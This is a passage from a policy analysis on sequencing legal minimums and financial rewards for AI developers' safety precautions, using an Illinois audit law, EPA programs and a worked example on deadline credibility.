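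The case for combining a legal minimum with financial incentives to exceed it would be stronger if some developers neglect basic precautions that others take, and if audits can reliably detect this neglect. If the first Illinois audits find that every developer already exceeds any minimum regulators could sensibly set, the legal minimum would add little and the financial incentives would matter more.

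Governments could also offer rewards first and write rules later, as Arbel prefers. This makes sense if experts still disagree about which precautions work and the rewards pay for research that could settle the question. The strongest evidence for this approach would be safety tests that developers created because of the rewards and that regulators then found good enough to require. The case would also be stronger if the benefits lasted, but the EPA's Climate Wise program, which encouraged companies to cut greenhouse gases, changed their behavior for only a year or two, according to Coglianese and Nash.

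Congress may never pass a rule it postpones, and postponing it removes the threat that made some companies participate. Congress could reduce this risk by passing a minimum rule now that takes effect automatically if too few developers have met the program's standard by a fixed date. This would keep a threat in place without another vote.

A third possibility is to pass the rule now, delay its start and reward developers that comply early. The Clean Air Act did this for toxic pollution, giving plants up to six extra years to meet a standard if they had cut emissions by 90 percent before the EPA proposed it.

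How well this works depends on whether companies believe the deadline. In the earlier example, suppose the $30 million of work would also count toward the future rule. If the rule is certain, the developer will have to spend the money anyway, so even a small reward can persuade it to start early. If the rule has only a 50 percent chance of taking effect, the early work is worth $15 million to the developer. The $10 million reward brings that to $25 million, which is still less than the work costs, so the developer waits. The reward is enough only if the rule's chance of taking effect exceeds two-thirds. Defense contractors that doubted the Pentagon's original cybersecurity deadline turned out to be right.

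If developers act after a law passes but before it binds them, that would be good evidence for this order. Illinois offers a partial test, because its law takes effect in January 2027 but its audits begin a year later. A company that hires an auditor in 2027 could be responding to either the law or the accord, but what the auditor examines would help show which. A company preparing for the Illinois law would ask its auditor to check its compliance with the Act, while one that only wanted to satisfy the accord could choose a much narrower review.
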